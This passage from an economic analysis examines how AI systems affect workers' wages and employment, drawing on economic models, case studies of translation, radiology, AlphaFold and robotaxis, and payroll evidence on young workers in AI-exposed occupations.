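Two recent models include these effects in a whole economy. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, sort workers into three groups. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do work that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as software architects, are needed to build AI and also work in the rest of the economy. A third group, including nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. Jackson and Kanik assume that people cannot change groups and that everyone has a job.

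Firms start using AI once it is productive enough to compete with substitutable workers. From then on, pay in the three groups is

w_S = Y × (a_S − gE) / L_S

w_C = Y × (a_C + gE) / L_C

w_F = Y × a_F / L_F

The subscripts S, C and F stand for the substitutable, complementary and third groups. Y is output, and L is the number of people in each group. The three values of a add up to 1 and give each group's share of income before AI. E is the fraction of output that the economy spends on AI, and g is the weight of complementary workers in building it. As AI improves, E rises and income shifts from substitutable to complementary workers. The third group keeps a constant share, so its pay grows as fast as output.

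Jackson and Kanik illustrate the model with three groups of equal size and initial pay, and assume that both substitutable and complementary workers help build AI (g = 0.5). The formulas then give the following changes since firms first used AI.

| AI productivity (1 when firms first use it) | Output | Substitutable pay | Complementary pay | Third group's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +5% | −35% | +46% | +5% |
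| 1.7 | +10% | −45% | +65% | +10% |
| 10.4 | +100% | 0 | +200% | +100% |

Substitutable workers lose a third of their pay while output grows by only 5 per cent. Their pay is at the wage ceiling, the price of the AI that can replace them, so it falls as AI gets cheaper. By the second row, AI has taken over all their old work and they have moved into building AI. Their pay then grows with output, but AI has to become about six times more productive before their pay returns to its original level. If they have no part in building AI (g = 1), their pay never recovers.

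Complementary workers' pay relative to substitutable workers' depends only on how productive AI is and how it is built:

w_C / w_S = (A × Φ)^(1/g)

A is AI's productivity and Φ is a constant that depends on g. The number of people in each group does not appear in the formula. So while AI is still spreading, retraining translators as software architects would help those who switched without narrowing the pay gap for those who did not. With more architects, AI becomes cheaper to build, which lowers the remaining translators' pay as much as the architects'.

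Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI. It would charge more, so AI would spread more slowly and the pay of workers AI can replace would fall less, but total output would be lower.

The model gives a clear order of losses, but it assumes which workers belong in each group. Jackson and Kanik place doctors in the third group, while Autor and Thompson think AI may take over doctors' diagnoses. In the model, people also build AI without chips or electricity, so when AI is sold competitively, all income is wages and total wages must rise with output. The model can therefore show how wages move between groups of workers, but not a shift from wages to the owners of capital.

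### When displaced workers move into physical work

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) instead lets workers move freely in an economy that combines the output of two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely, and AI can take over its tasks one by one. The physical sector covers work that requires someone to be there, including surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court. The two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, because a better recipe, for example, is of little use without a cook.

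As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move to the physical sector. Their share there starts at about 30 per cent. In the baseline version, pay depends on just two things that statisticians could measure, total output Y and the share β of workers in the physical sector:

pay is proportional to (Y / β)^(1/0.6)

Pay falls when β grows by a larger percentage than output. Suppose automation raises output by 3 per cent. If the physical sector's share of workers rises from 30 to 30.5 per cent, pay rises by about 2 per cent. If the share rises to 32 per cent, pay falls by about 6 per cent, because more people share the same kitchens, vehicles and hospital wards.

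Pay can fall only if the intelligence sector's share of employment shrinks, but a smaller share does not guarantee a fall. Pay is certain to fall if β grows by a larger percentage than the intelligence sector's output. Kording and Marinescu cite a study that found that occupations less exposed to AI, such as food preparation, lost employment share because firms that did not use AI grew more slowly. If this pattern is general, AI should so far be raising average pay.

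In the baseline simulation, pay rises during the early stages of automation, then falls steeply as the last intelligence tasks are automated. Cheap AI makes everyone more productive at first, but the effect of crowding later outweighs this gain. If this is right, an early rise in pay is weak evidence of what will follow.

The rise and fall in pay depends heavily on the model's settings, though. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to produce it. When they raise the weight of the physical sector in output from 0.2 to 0.35, pay rises throughout. Doubling physical capital makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher. The baseline also holds the amount of AI fixed while AI takes over more tasks, which is hard to reconcile with current investment. When AI capital doubles every six months and automation takes five years, pay never falls. It rises quickly, then levels off because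 the physical sector limits what more AI can add. Pay dips on the way to full automation if AI capital doubles only every two years and customers readily accept online substitutes for physical goods and services, with an elasticity of 1.33 between the sectors.

The two models give different predictions for nurses' pay. In Jackson and Kanik's, it rises with output because displaced translators cannot become nurses. In Kording and Marinescu's, everyone earns the same wage, so when displaced office workers move into physical work, nurses' pay falls along with theirs. Which model fits a particular job better depends largely on how long it takes to qualify. A laid-off clerk can start in a warehouse within weeks but needs years to become a nurse. If AI pushes many people out of office work, pay may therefore weaken early in physical jobs that need little training, even where AI can do none of the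 tasks.

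## Sorting particular AI systems: seven cases

The task models can identify which workers gain and which lose, but only once we know how much expertise each task requires and how strongly sales respond to price. Most of that information isn't available when a product launches. Labelling a product a "complement" or a "substitute" takes much less information, because anyone can see what the product delivers. To test how well the labels predict on their own, we can apply them to real systems first, and only then look at the jobs and pay of the people who did the work.

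Here, a system counts as replacing labour if it delivers what workers sell, and as complementing labour if workers use its output to make what they sell. If a system replaces labour, wage income in that line of work should fall, through fewer jobs, lower pay or both, whereas jobs and pay should hold up or improve if it complements labour.

Four of the seven systems each do one kind of work, and by this rule all four replace labour. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which structural biologists otherwise establish by experiment. Systems that read medical images look for signs of disease, as radiologists do. Machine translation produces translations, and driverless taxis provide rides.

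The other three cases run on general-purpose language models. Under the rule, a support assistant complements labour because it suggests replies that a human agent can use or ignore, and a support bot replaces labour because it answers the customer itself. Among coding tools, an assistant that suggests the next few lines complements programmers, whereas an agent that takes a request and returns working software replaces them.

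### A support assistant

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents with and without it over the same months. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster and slightly worse. Customers were also in a better mood, and fewer agents quit.

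The tool clearly makes agents more productive, but their wage income could still rise or fall. If each agent resolves 15 per cent more issues an hour and the number of issues stays the same, a call centre needs 13 per cent fewer hours of work, so 870 people could do the work of 1,000. In the tax-return example, a lower price brought in enough new clients to save jobs. That is less likely here, because few customers contact a helpline more often when the company's costs fall. Lower turnover helps the agents who stay but leaves fewer openings for new ones.

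Experienced agents' pay may be at more risk than anyone's job. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported suggestive evidence that the assistant passes on know-how that the better agents had never written down. If newcomers can perform almost as well as veterans, the employer has less reason to pay extra for experience. The published results cover output, quality and retention but not pay or the number of jobs, so they neither confirm nor refute the prediction that both will hold up.

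### Machine translation

Translators have competed with machines that produce the same product for much longer than support agents have. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) reports that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. In the underlying research, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets after Google released the app in 2010. Because heavy use of the app might reflect something else about a place, such as a weak local market for professional translation, they checked the result with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that uses only the differences in adoption that have an outside cause.

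National figures show a similar pattern. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of US translators and interpreters slowed sharply around 2010, and their pay relative to the average worker's began to fall at about that time. Since then their share of all US jobs has dropped almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the national average for the first time. These figures exclude freelancers, who are probably worse off because they have no long-term contracts.

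The newspaper's interviews show how pay fell while people were still doing the work. Many agencies stopped paying for translation from scratch and now pay freelancers to correct machine translations, which the trade calls post-editing. One large subtitling agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. A translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. If post-editing only doubled the translator's speed, hourly pay would fall by 40 per cent. A translator in Taiwan told the newspaper that careful post-editing was two or three times harder than translating, because the editor has to scrutinise both texts at once.

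In post-editing, a person reads every line, and a survey of AI use might well count it as complementary. Translators still lost most of their rate. Autor and Thompson's account of expertise fits what happened. The machine took over the difficult part, working out how to convey meaning in another language, and left a more routine job. Many experienced translators refuse the new work, and less skilled people have stepped in. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled after a similar change, but the number of translators is falling. Some companies now accept the machine's version without editing, so the remaining routine task is disappearing too.

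The prediction was right for translators, whose relative pay started to slip when machine translation was still much worse than a professional's work. Even so, the cheap substitute took some new work from them and lowered what clients thought the rest was worth.

### Freelance work, coding and support bots

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to many kinds of work in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They sorted more than 3 million job postings on a large freelancing platform into 116 groups by the skills that clients asked for. A group is "substitutable" if a non-expert could do the job with the help of a language model, as with blog writing and translation. It is "complementary" if a model makes experts much more productive but the job still needs an expert, as with most programming. The remaining groups are "unaffected". The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o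 to draft the labels and changed those they disagreed with.

They then compared postings before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, with data running to September 2023.

| Type of work | Groups | Postings, relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | 12 | −24% |
| Complementary | 59 | No significant change |
| Complementary, postings for novices | 59 | −15% |
| Writing "About us" pages | 1 | −59% |
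| Blog writing | 1 | −20% |
| Western European translation | 1 | −23% |
| Building AI chatbots | 1 | +179% |

Unaffected work grew by 17 per cent over the same period, so substitutable postings fell by less in absolute terms. Teutloff and colleagues put the absolute fall at 7 per cent by subtracting 24 from 17, but compounding the two changes gives about 11 per cent. The decline was concentrated in jobs of three weeks or less. Demand for translation fell more in Western European languages than in less common ones such as Arabic and Hebrew, where language models perform worse, which suggests that the models caused the decline.

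The labels are less independent of the outcome than they look. Teutloff and colleagues assigned them after ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4o may have learned from text that already discussed ChatGPT's effect on writers. Their definition also differs from full replacement. When a non-expert can do a job with a model's help, the client may do it without hiring anyone, which probably explains some of the missing postings. Postings measure how often clients look for freelancers, and the study does not show what freelancers earned in total.

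The same data come closest to a test of coding assistants. Teutloff and colleagues cite an experiment in which GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, raised developers' speed by more than 50 per cent, with the largest gains among the least experienced. If such tools complement programmers, demand for programmers should have held up or grown. Results varied by programming skill. Postings for machine learning rose by about a quarter, while the groups built around JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic languages of web pages, did worst.

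The fall in postings for novices is harder to reconcile with the label, because novices gained most from AI help in laboratory tests and in the call centre. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that a company's own junior staff became productive enough for it to stop hiring junior freelancers. If so, an AI system can complement the novices a company already employs and replace the ones it would otherwise have hired. The 15 per cent figure covers all complementary work, though, with no separate figure for programming.

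Coding agents, which write whole programs, arrived after these data end. The Financial Times reports that experienced developers now write little code by hand and spend more of their time coordinating people and agents and judging the results. This is close to what Autor and Thompson predicted for senior engineers. The newspaper also says entry-level jobs are at risk because routine coding was a larger part of them, but it relies on interviews and earlier reporting rather than employment figures. The economy-wide payroll data are better evidence on young programmers, though they cannot separate the effects of agents from those of assistants.

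The freelance data show only that companies wanted support bots that answer alone. Postings for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, which helps the builders but may hurt human agents. Customers may slow the change. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people became less willing to buy a product when they knew that a machine was providing the customer service. A company that loses sales this way has a reason to keep some human agents, even if the bot costs far less per conversation. There is not yet a study of these bots comparable in quality to the call-centre study, so the prediction for them is undecided.

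### Medical image readers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that AI would soon eliminate the radiology profession (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). By 2025 the average US radiologist earned $571,000.

Hospitals already have the software, so a lack of products does not explain why the prediction was wrong. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology. Yet there were more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

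Demand is the main explanation. *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (Issue Number One, 2026) reports that an ageing population and rising cancer rates have increased the need for scans beyond what the existing workforce can handle. Software that saves a radiologist an hour a day therefore shortens the queue instead of eliminating a job. The time saved has also been modest. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed for the article, compared medical AI with the self-driving cars of about 2010, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

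Radiologists also do more than read scans. They advise other doctors on what a finding means, and interventional radiologists use images to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that interventional radiologists' pay rose by 10.8 per cent that year, the fastest of any medical specialty, while pay for radiology in general rose by 6.6 per cent. Pay therefore grew fastest in the part of the field that depends least on interpreting images, although shortages of particular specialists could also explain this.

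Rules have also helped keep people in the job. Developing a device, testing it on patients and winning approval can take around eight years, so hospitals in 2026 still use devices based on ideas from well before the recent advances in AI.

Rising pay does not show that AI had no effect, since radiologists might have earned even more without it. Radiology Business' *Radiologists among employers' 5 most-requested specialists, staffing firm says* reports much weaker growth, with radiologists' starting pay up only 1 per cent to $500,000, though it attributes the strong demand to the growing number of older patients. Hinton's forecast was still wrong, because the profession is larger and better paid ten years later.

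### Protein-structure prediction

AlphaFold looks like an even better candidate for replacing people. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained free access to its predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Before that, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, scientists had solved the structures of about 8 per cent of the proteins in Swiss-Prot, a standard reference database. If a prediction is as good as an experiment, laboratories should then have done fewer experiments.

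*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper on AlphaFold's effects, finds that the rate at which scientists determine protein structures by experiment has remained almost unchanged. Researchers use AlphaFold's predictions to make those experiments easier. According to the NBER digest, AlphaFold supplied the starting templates for more than half of the new structures in one category by the end of the study period.

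Basic research on proteins whose structures were unknown before the predictions also rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Early-stage drug development has not yet increased, so the extra work has mostly been in university laboratories.

The Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* (2025) reports more favourable results. Publication rates were 2.5 per cent higher for researchers linked to AlphaFold 2 and 5.1 per cent higher for linked laboratories. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights another result from the analysis, an increase of more than 40 per cent in users' submissions of novel experimental structures. Google DeepMind paid for the work, although the lab's *Impacts of AI in science* states that the lab kept control of the methods and the report.

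Both sets of findings can be true. Early adopters of a new tool are often scientists who would have produced more anyway, and they can submit more structures while the field's total hardly changes. The working paper's evidence is better for judging replacement because it covers the whole field, not only the tool's users. Neither analysis suggests that experimenters lost work.

By the rule, AlphaFold should have been labelled as complementing labour from the start. Its predicted structures have the same form as measured ones, but structural biologists use the predictions to help produce the measurements. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) classes AlphaFold as a typical augmenting technology because experimenters still have to verify and refine its predictions. Someone who worked in a laboratory could have known this in 2021, but someone who knew only the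 system's output would probably have classed it as replacing labour.

None of these studies measures scientists' pay or the number of posts, both of which depend on grants at least as much as on the cost of determining a protein structure. The AlphaFold case is therefore better evidence about whether work disappeared than about wages.

### Driverless taxis

A robotaxi provides the entire service a taxi driver sells, and robotaxis now operate on a large enough scale to have a visible effect on drivers' earnings. By the end of 2025, about 8,000 were in commercial service in around 20 cities worldwide, more than twice as many as a year earlier (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Waymo, the largest US operator, completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California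 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Yu and colleagues have the clearest evidence of lost income. They used more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' earnings to estimate the short-run effect of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, in Wuhan. They compared the change in income among drivers who faced the new competition with the change among drivers who did not (a difference-in-differences design), and found that average daily income fell by 10.9 per cent.

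In a survey by the same researchers, drivers also reported longer hours, more stress and a stronger wish to find other work. With longer hours, hourly income must have fallen by more than daily income. If hours rose by 5 per cent, for example, hourly income would have fallen by about 15 per cent.

Shen and colleagues, working with a ride-hailing company in Asia, found an apparently opposite effect. When a customer requested either a robotaxi or an ordinary car, the app sent whichever was available, so chance largely decided who got a robotaxi. People who rode in one later took 23.2 per cent more rides a week. They also booked 10.2 per cent more rides when they asked only for an ordinary car. Robotaxis therefore increased demand for this company's human drivers.

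Part of that increase came from trips that drivers elsewhere lost. Customers who used several apps moved some of their trips to this one in areas with robotaxis and used it less in areas without them. Shen and colleagues find that customers who used only one app also rode more, which suggests some new demand. But they follow one company's customers, while Yu and colleagues follow taxi drivers, who may have lost the trips that the app gained.

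The American evidence is mixed and comes mostly from Gridwise, a company that collects earnings data from ride-hailing drivers. In January Gridwise (2026) reported on five US cities with robotaxis, using data from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in those cities as nationwide, and hourly pay fell in three of the five while it rose nationally. In October Tidmarsh (2026) cited Gridwise's analysis in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reporting that Los Angeles drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

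In San Francisco, by contrast, drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter than two years before, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which extends the data to mid-2026. Passengers paid the same median price, $16.95, but the ride-hailing platforms cut their fee from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Across the five cities the fee rate fell by 17.6 per cent, while it rose by 6.9 per cent elsewhere. The platforms may have given up part of their margin to keep human drivers on the road while robotaxis took customers. In that case, the platforms' income fell first. Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets.

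The research firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis account for 15 per cent of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). At a 15 per cent share, human drivers take in as much as they would have without robotaxis only if the total value of bookings is about 18 per cent higher.

Regulators can also preserve some of the work. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. For now, a passenger who wants the fastest route to an airport may need a human driver. Taxi drivers also do things other than drive, as researchers at George Washington University point out in GW Engineering's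 *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), and somebody has to do those things for a robotaxi. Salvador describes the result as work moving into other roles. Those roles require different skills, so a displaced driver does not automatically get one.

Employment in truck driving may be falling before autonomous trucks arrive. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road*, finds that employment in truck driving and the number of people getting commercial licences fall more in areas with greater exposure to autonomous vehicles. The remaining drivers work longer hours and are less likely to take on a mortgage. Salman links this pattern to expectations, since people stop training for a job they think will disappear. Huang hoped that long-haul drivers would move to local routes. If Salman is right, some are leaving the occupation instead, and those who stay could earn more for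 a while because drivers are scarce.

### How the labels scored

| System | Label | Predicted wage income | What happened | Score | Cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Complements | Holds or rises | 15% more issues resolved per hour; no figures for jobs or pay | Undecided | |
| Support bot | Replaces | Falls | More demand for people who build bots; no figures for agents | Undecided | |
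| Machine translation | Replaces | Falls | Share of US jobs down almost 20% from peak; pay below average | Right | |
| Coding tools | Assistants complement; agents replace | Holds or rises with assistants; falls with agents | Assistants: mixed demand for freelance programming. Agents: senior developers do different work; no figures for jobs or pay | Undecided for both | |
| Medical image reader | Replaces | Falls | More jobs, higher pay | Wrong | Demand grew; software did one task of many; slow approvals |
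| AlphaFold | Replaces | Falls | Experiments almost unchanged; pay not measured | Wrong about the work | Label wrong from the start |
| Driverless taxi | Replaces | Falls | Drivers' income down 10.9% in Wuhan; mixed in US cities | Right in Wuhan, undecided in the US | |

The label's two correct predictions and its two wrong ones all concern single-purpose systems. The label is easier to check for a narrow system, because one occupation does the same work and researchers know where to look for the effect, but it is no more accurate. Machine translation is less narrow than it was, since agencies now use language models that can do many other things.

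The hits and misses differ in whether the buyer can use the output as it is. A taxi passenger needs nothing more after the ride, and a growing number of companies publish machine translations unedited. A hospital still needs a doctor to decide what a finding means for the patient, and a structural biologist still wants to check a predicted protein structure against the real one. Whether the buyer can use the output as it is might be a better question to ask about support bots and coding agents than whether they can do the work. But this pattern comes from only four cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on new ones. The answer can also change as systems improve, as it did for translation when some agencies dropped the editing stage.

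The labels work somewhat better when researchers apply them to skills instead of whole jobs. *Beyond the Binary*, a Burning Glass Institute analysis of millions of US job postings, found that skills exposed to automation were 16 per cent more likely than ordinary skills to lose demand, while skills that AI could augment were 7 per cent more likely to gain it. These differences are modest. If half of all ordinary skills lost demand, 58 per cent of the automation-exposed ones would. The analysis also found that the jobs with the most automation had the most augmentation. Employers may want less of one of a project manager's skills and more of another, and the labels don't show which change will matter more for the manager's pay.

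## Employment and pay since 2022

The seven cases left the question open for most office work, because few researchers have followed the jobs and pay of people whose employers use general-purpose models. Payroll records and official surveys cover hundreds of occupations, so economists can use them to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or already does.

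According to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (September)*, US unemployment was 4.18 per cent in September 2026, about a quarter of a point lower than a year earlier. These data show no general loss of jobs. But young and junior workers in exposed occupations seem to be losing wage income, and researchers disagree about whether they are losing it through fewer jobs or lower pay. One study tests whether using AI to automate work is associated with larger losses than using it to complement workers.

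### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data to June 2026. They follow the same firms every month from January 2021, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

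ADP assigns each job title to an occupation. The economists sort these occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how much a language model could help with or take over each task. Cleaners, plumbers and warehouse labourers are in the least exposed group, nurses and lorry drivers are in the middle, and software developers are in the most exposed group.

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

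Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed groups, similar to the growth in the other groups.

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. The exposure scores are older than those data, so anyone who used them in 2025 to predict which young workers would fall further behind would have been right on average. But exposure counts tasks that AI could speed up as well as tasks it could take over, so this success is weak evidence about the difference between complements and substitutes.

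The gap is also wider in places where people use AI more. In the states with the highest use of Anthropic's Claude models relative to their workforce, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent. The fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, although states that use Claude heavily may also have more technology firms that overhired during the pandemic.

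### Fewer hires and steady base pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears at a firm and a departure when a worker disappears from it. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at every age and every level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, the departure rate fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones, so the employment gap between them comes from hiring rather than dismissals.

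An employer can shrink its youngest group of workers without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 40 workers aged 22 to 25, and ten of them turn 26 each year. If it hires seven replacements a year instead of ten, the group shrinks to 31 in three years. The people who lose out are those the firm would otherwise have hired.

A general slowdown in hiring could produce part of this pattern without AI. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their recruits start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze affects that age group most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and unexposed jobs hire in more similar ways. They found a similar gap in both. A Californian study they cite, by Hyman and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees,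 so departures may yet contribute to the pattern.

Trends in base pay differ little by age or exposure to AI. Average pay can rise simply because a firm stops hiring beginners, so the economists also looked separately at new recruits and people who stayed with the same firm. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure, and for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are all small compared with the gap in employment.

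Base pay has not changed, so the wage income of exposed young workers as a group is short by about 19 per cent, the same as their employment. Pay may not have changed because employers adjust it slowly. Another reason is that AI takes over expert tasks in some jobs and routine tasks in others, which pushes pay in opposite directions.

ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, overtime, commission, shares and tips, which make up a large part of earnings in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. If a software company halved the shares it grants to new engineers, the figures would not show the cut.

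### Automating use against complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test the distinction itself. They use Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, in which a model labels each conversation as automating, complementary or neither. They give each occupation three scores: how much of Claude's use relates to its tasks, how much of that use is automating, and how much is complementary. Because the scores are on different scales, the researchers convert them to standard deviations, which measure how far a typical occupation lies from the average.

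They then run a regression for each age group. It predicts the change in an occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026 by multiplying each of the occupation's three scores by a weight and adding the results. The weights are chosen to bring these predictions as close as possible to the actual changes, with occupations that have more workers counting for more. Because all three scores are included together, the weight on automating use reflects differences between occupations with the same overall and complementary use. Otherwise, an occupation might seem to lose jobs because of automating use when it simply used AI a lot.

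Each weight in the table is the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of that kind of use. A dagger marks results that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no relation. The first three results columns use the labels Anthropic published in March 2025, and the last two use its releases from September 2025 to April 2026.

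| Age | Automating use | Complementary use | Overall use | Automating use, later labels | Complementary use, later labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8† | +1.6 | −2.9 | −8.4† | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6† | +1.0 | 0.0 | −4.1† | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 | −1.8† | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4† | −2.0 | −0.8 | +2.4† |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7† | −0.4 | +1.4† |

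Among occupations with the same overall use of AI and the same complementary use, the regression predicts that employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 20 points less where automating use was one standard deviation above average than where it was one standard deviation below. For people in their forties, the predicted difference is less than two points.

Allowing for chance, the true figure for the youngest workers is probably between −13 and −6 for automating use and between −2.5 and +5.7 for complementary use. The data therefore don't show whether complementary use slightly helps young workers, slightly harms them or has no effect. Their estimate for complementary use is positive with one set of labels and negative with the other. The gain of 2.4 points for people in their forties is the same with both.

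The distinction helps predict where employment falls, since automating use of AI is associated with lower employment and complementary use is not. But the loss associated with automating use is about twelve times as large for people in their early twenties as for people in their forties. Classifying an occupation, or the AI system its workers use, doesn't distinguish a trainee from a 45-year-old manager in the same office, so predicting whose wage income falls first also requires knowing workers' age or experience.

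The timing of the labels is a more serious problem for forecasting. Anthropic published the first set 28 months into the 43-month period, when many of the changes in employment had already happened. Accounting firms, for example, might have stopped recruiting trainees in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, then given the routine work to a model in 2024. By 2025 accounting would have a lot of automating use and few young staff, and the regression would give automating use a negative weight even though the cut in hiring came first. A true forecast would use the labels from March 2025 and compare them only with later changes in employment. Similar results with later labels don't solve this problem, because those labels were published even further into the period.

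### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Education is the greatest difficulty in attributing the results to AI. Among firms observed from 2018, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 17.9 points less in the group of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference falls to 9.1 points and is only marginally distinguishable from chance. In the larger set of firms observed from 2021, the same comparison reduces the difference from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which could easily be chance.

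Which figure is better depends on why controlling for education changes the estimate. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates. If something unrelated to AI hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure, which controls for education, is closer to the effect of AI. If AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of that effect. The economists treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

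Some evidence supports the larger figure. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and this pattern extends to workers up to age 30. Worse university teaching could not have caused that. However, in occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, employment declined with little difference between more and less exposed jobs. The regression on automating and complementary use does not control for education, so some of its 10 per cent may also reflect other problems facing young graduates.

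Part of the decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations came before ChatGPT. These occupations did well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, employment of young workers in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its starting level in late 2022 and then dropping another 17 points. If firms had only been undoing a pandemic boom, the fall should have ended in late 2022. The timing of the further fall fits AI, but it would also fit any other lasting change that began to hurt young office workers at about the same time.

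Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation for the gap. The US central bank began to raise rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, but the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity changes the estimate by a tenth of a point. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

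Remote work is a more contested explanation. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners they rarely meet. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler find that much of the link between AI exposure and hiring disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same method to the ADP records, the link with AI grows and the link with remote work weakens. The difference must therefore come from the data, and neither source covers the whole labour market.

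The gap may also be smaller nationwide than in ADP's records, which can be compared with the American Community Survey, a large official survey, for 2022 to 2024.

| Industry | Gap in ADP | Gap in the official survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

Each figure is employment growth among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations minus growth in the least exposed, in percentage points. The two sources give similar figures for white-collar industries but different ones for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may come from the survey, because the US Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers in 2024. Unweighted counts of respondents give an overall gap of −4.7.

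ADP's sample also has few firms with fewer than ten employees and relatively many exposed occupations. If small firms hired the young people that larger ones no longer hired, the national loss would be smaller than the sample implies. The economist Tucker, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found the same pattern by age and industry in government payroll data, so the direction seems right even if the size does not.

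Comparisons within the same firm have become less certain. In August 2025 economists estimated that firms' employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 per cent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for other changes at each firm. After they improved the matching of job titles and added newer data, the same calculation gave a fall of about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12 per cent. If exposure measured the threat from AI exactly, the most exposed group should have lost more than the second.

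### Codified and tacit knowledge

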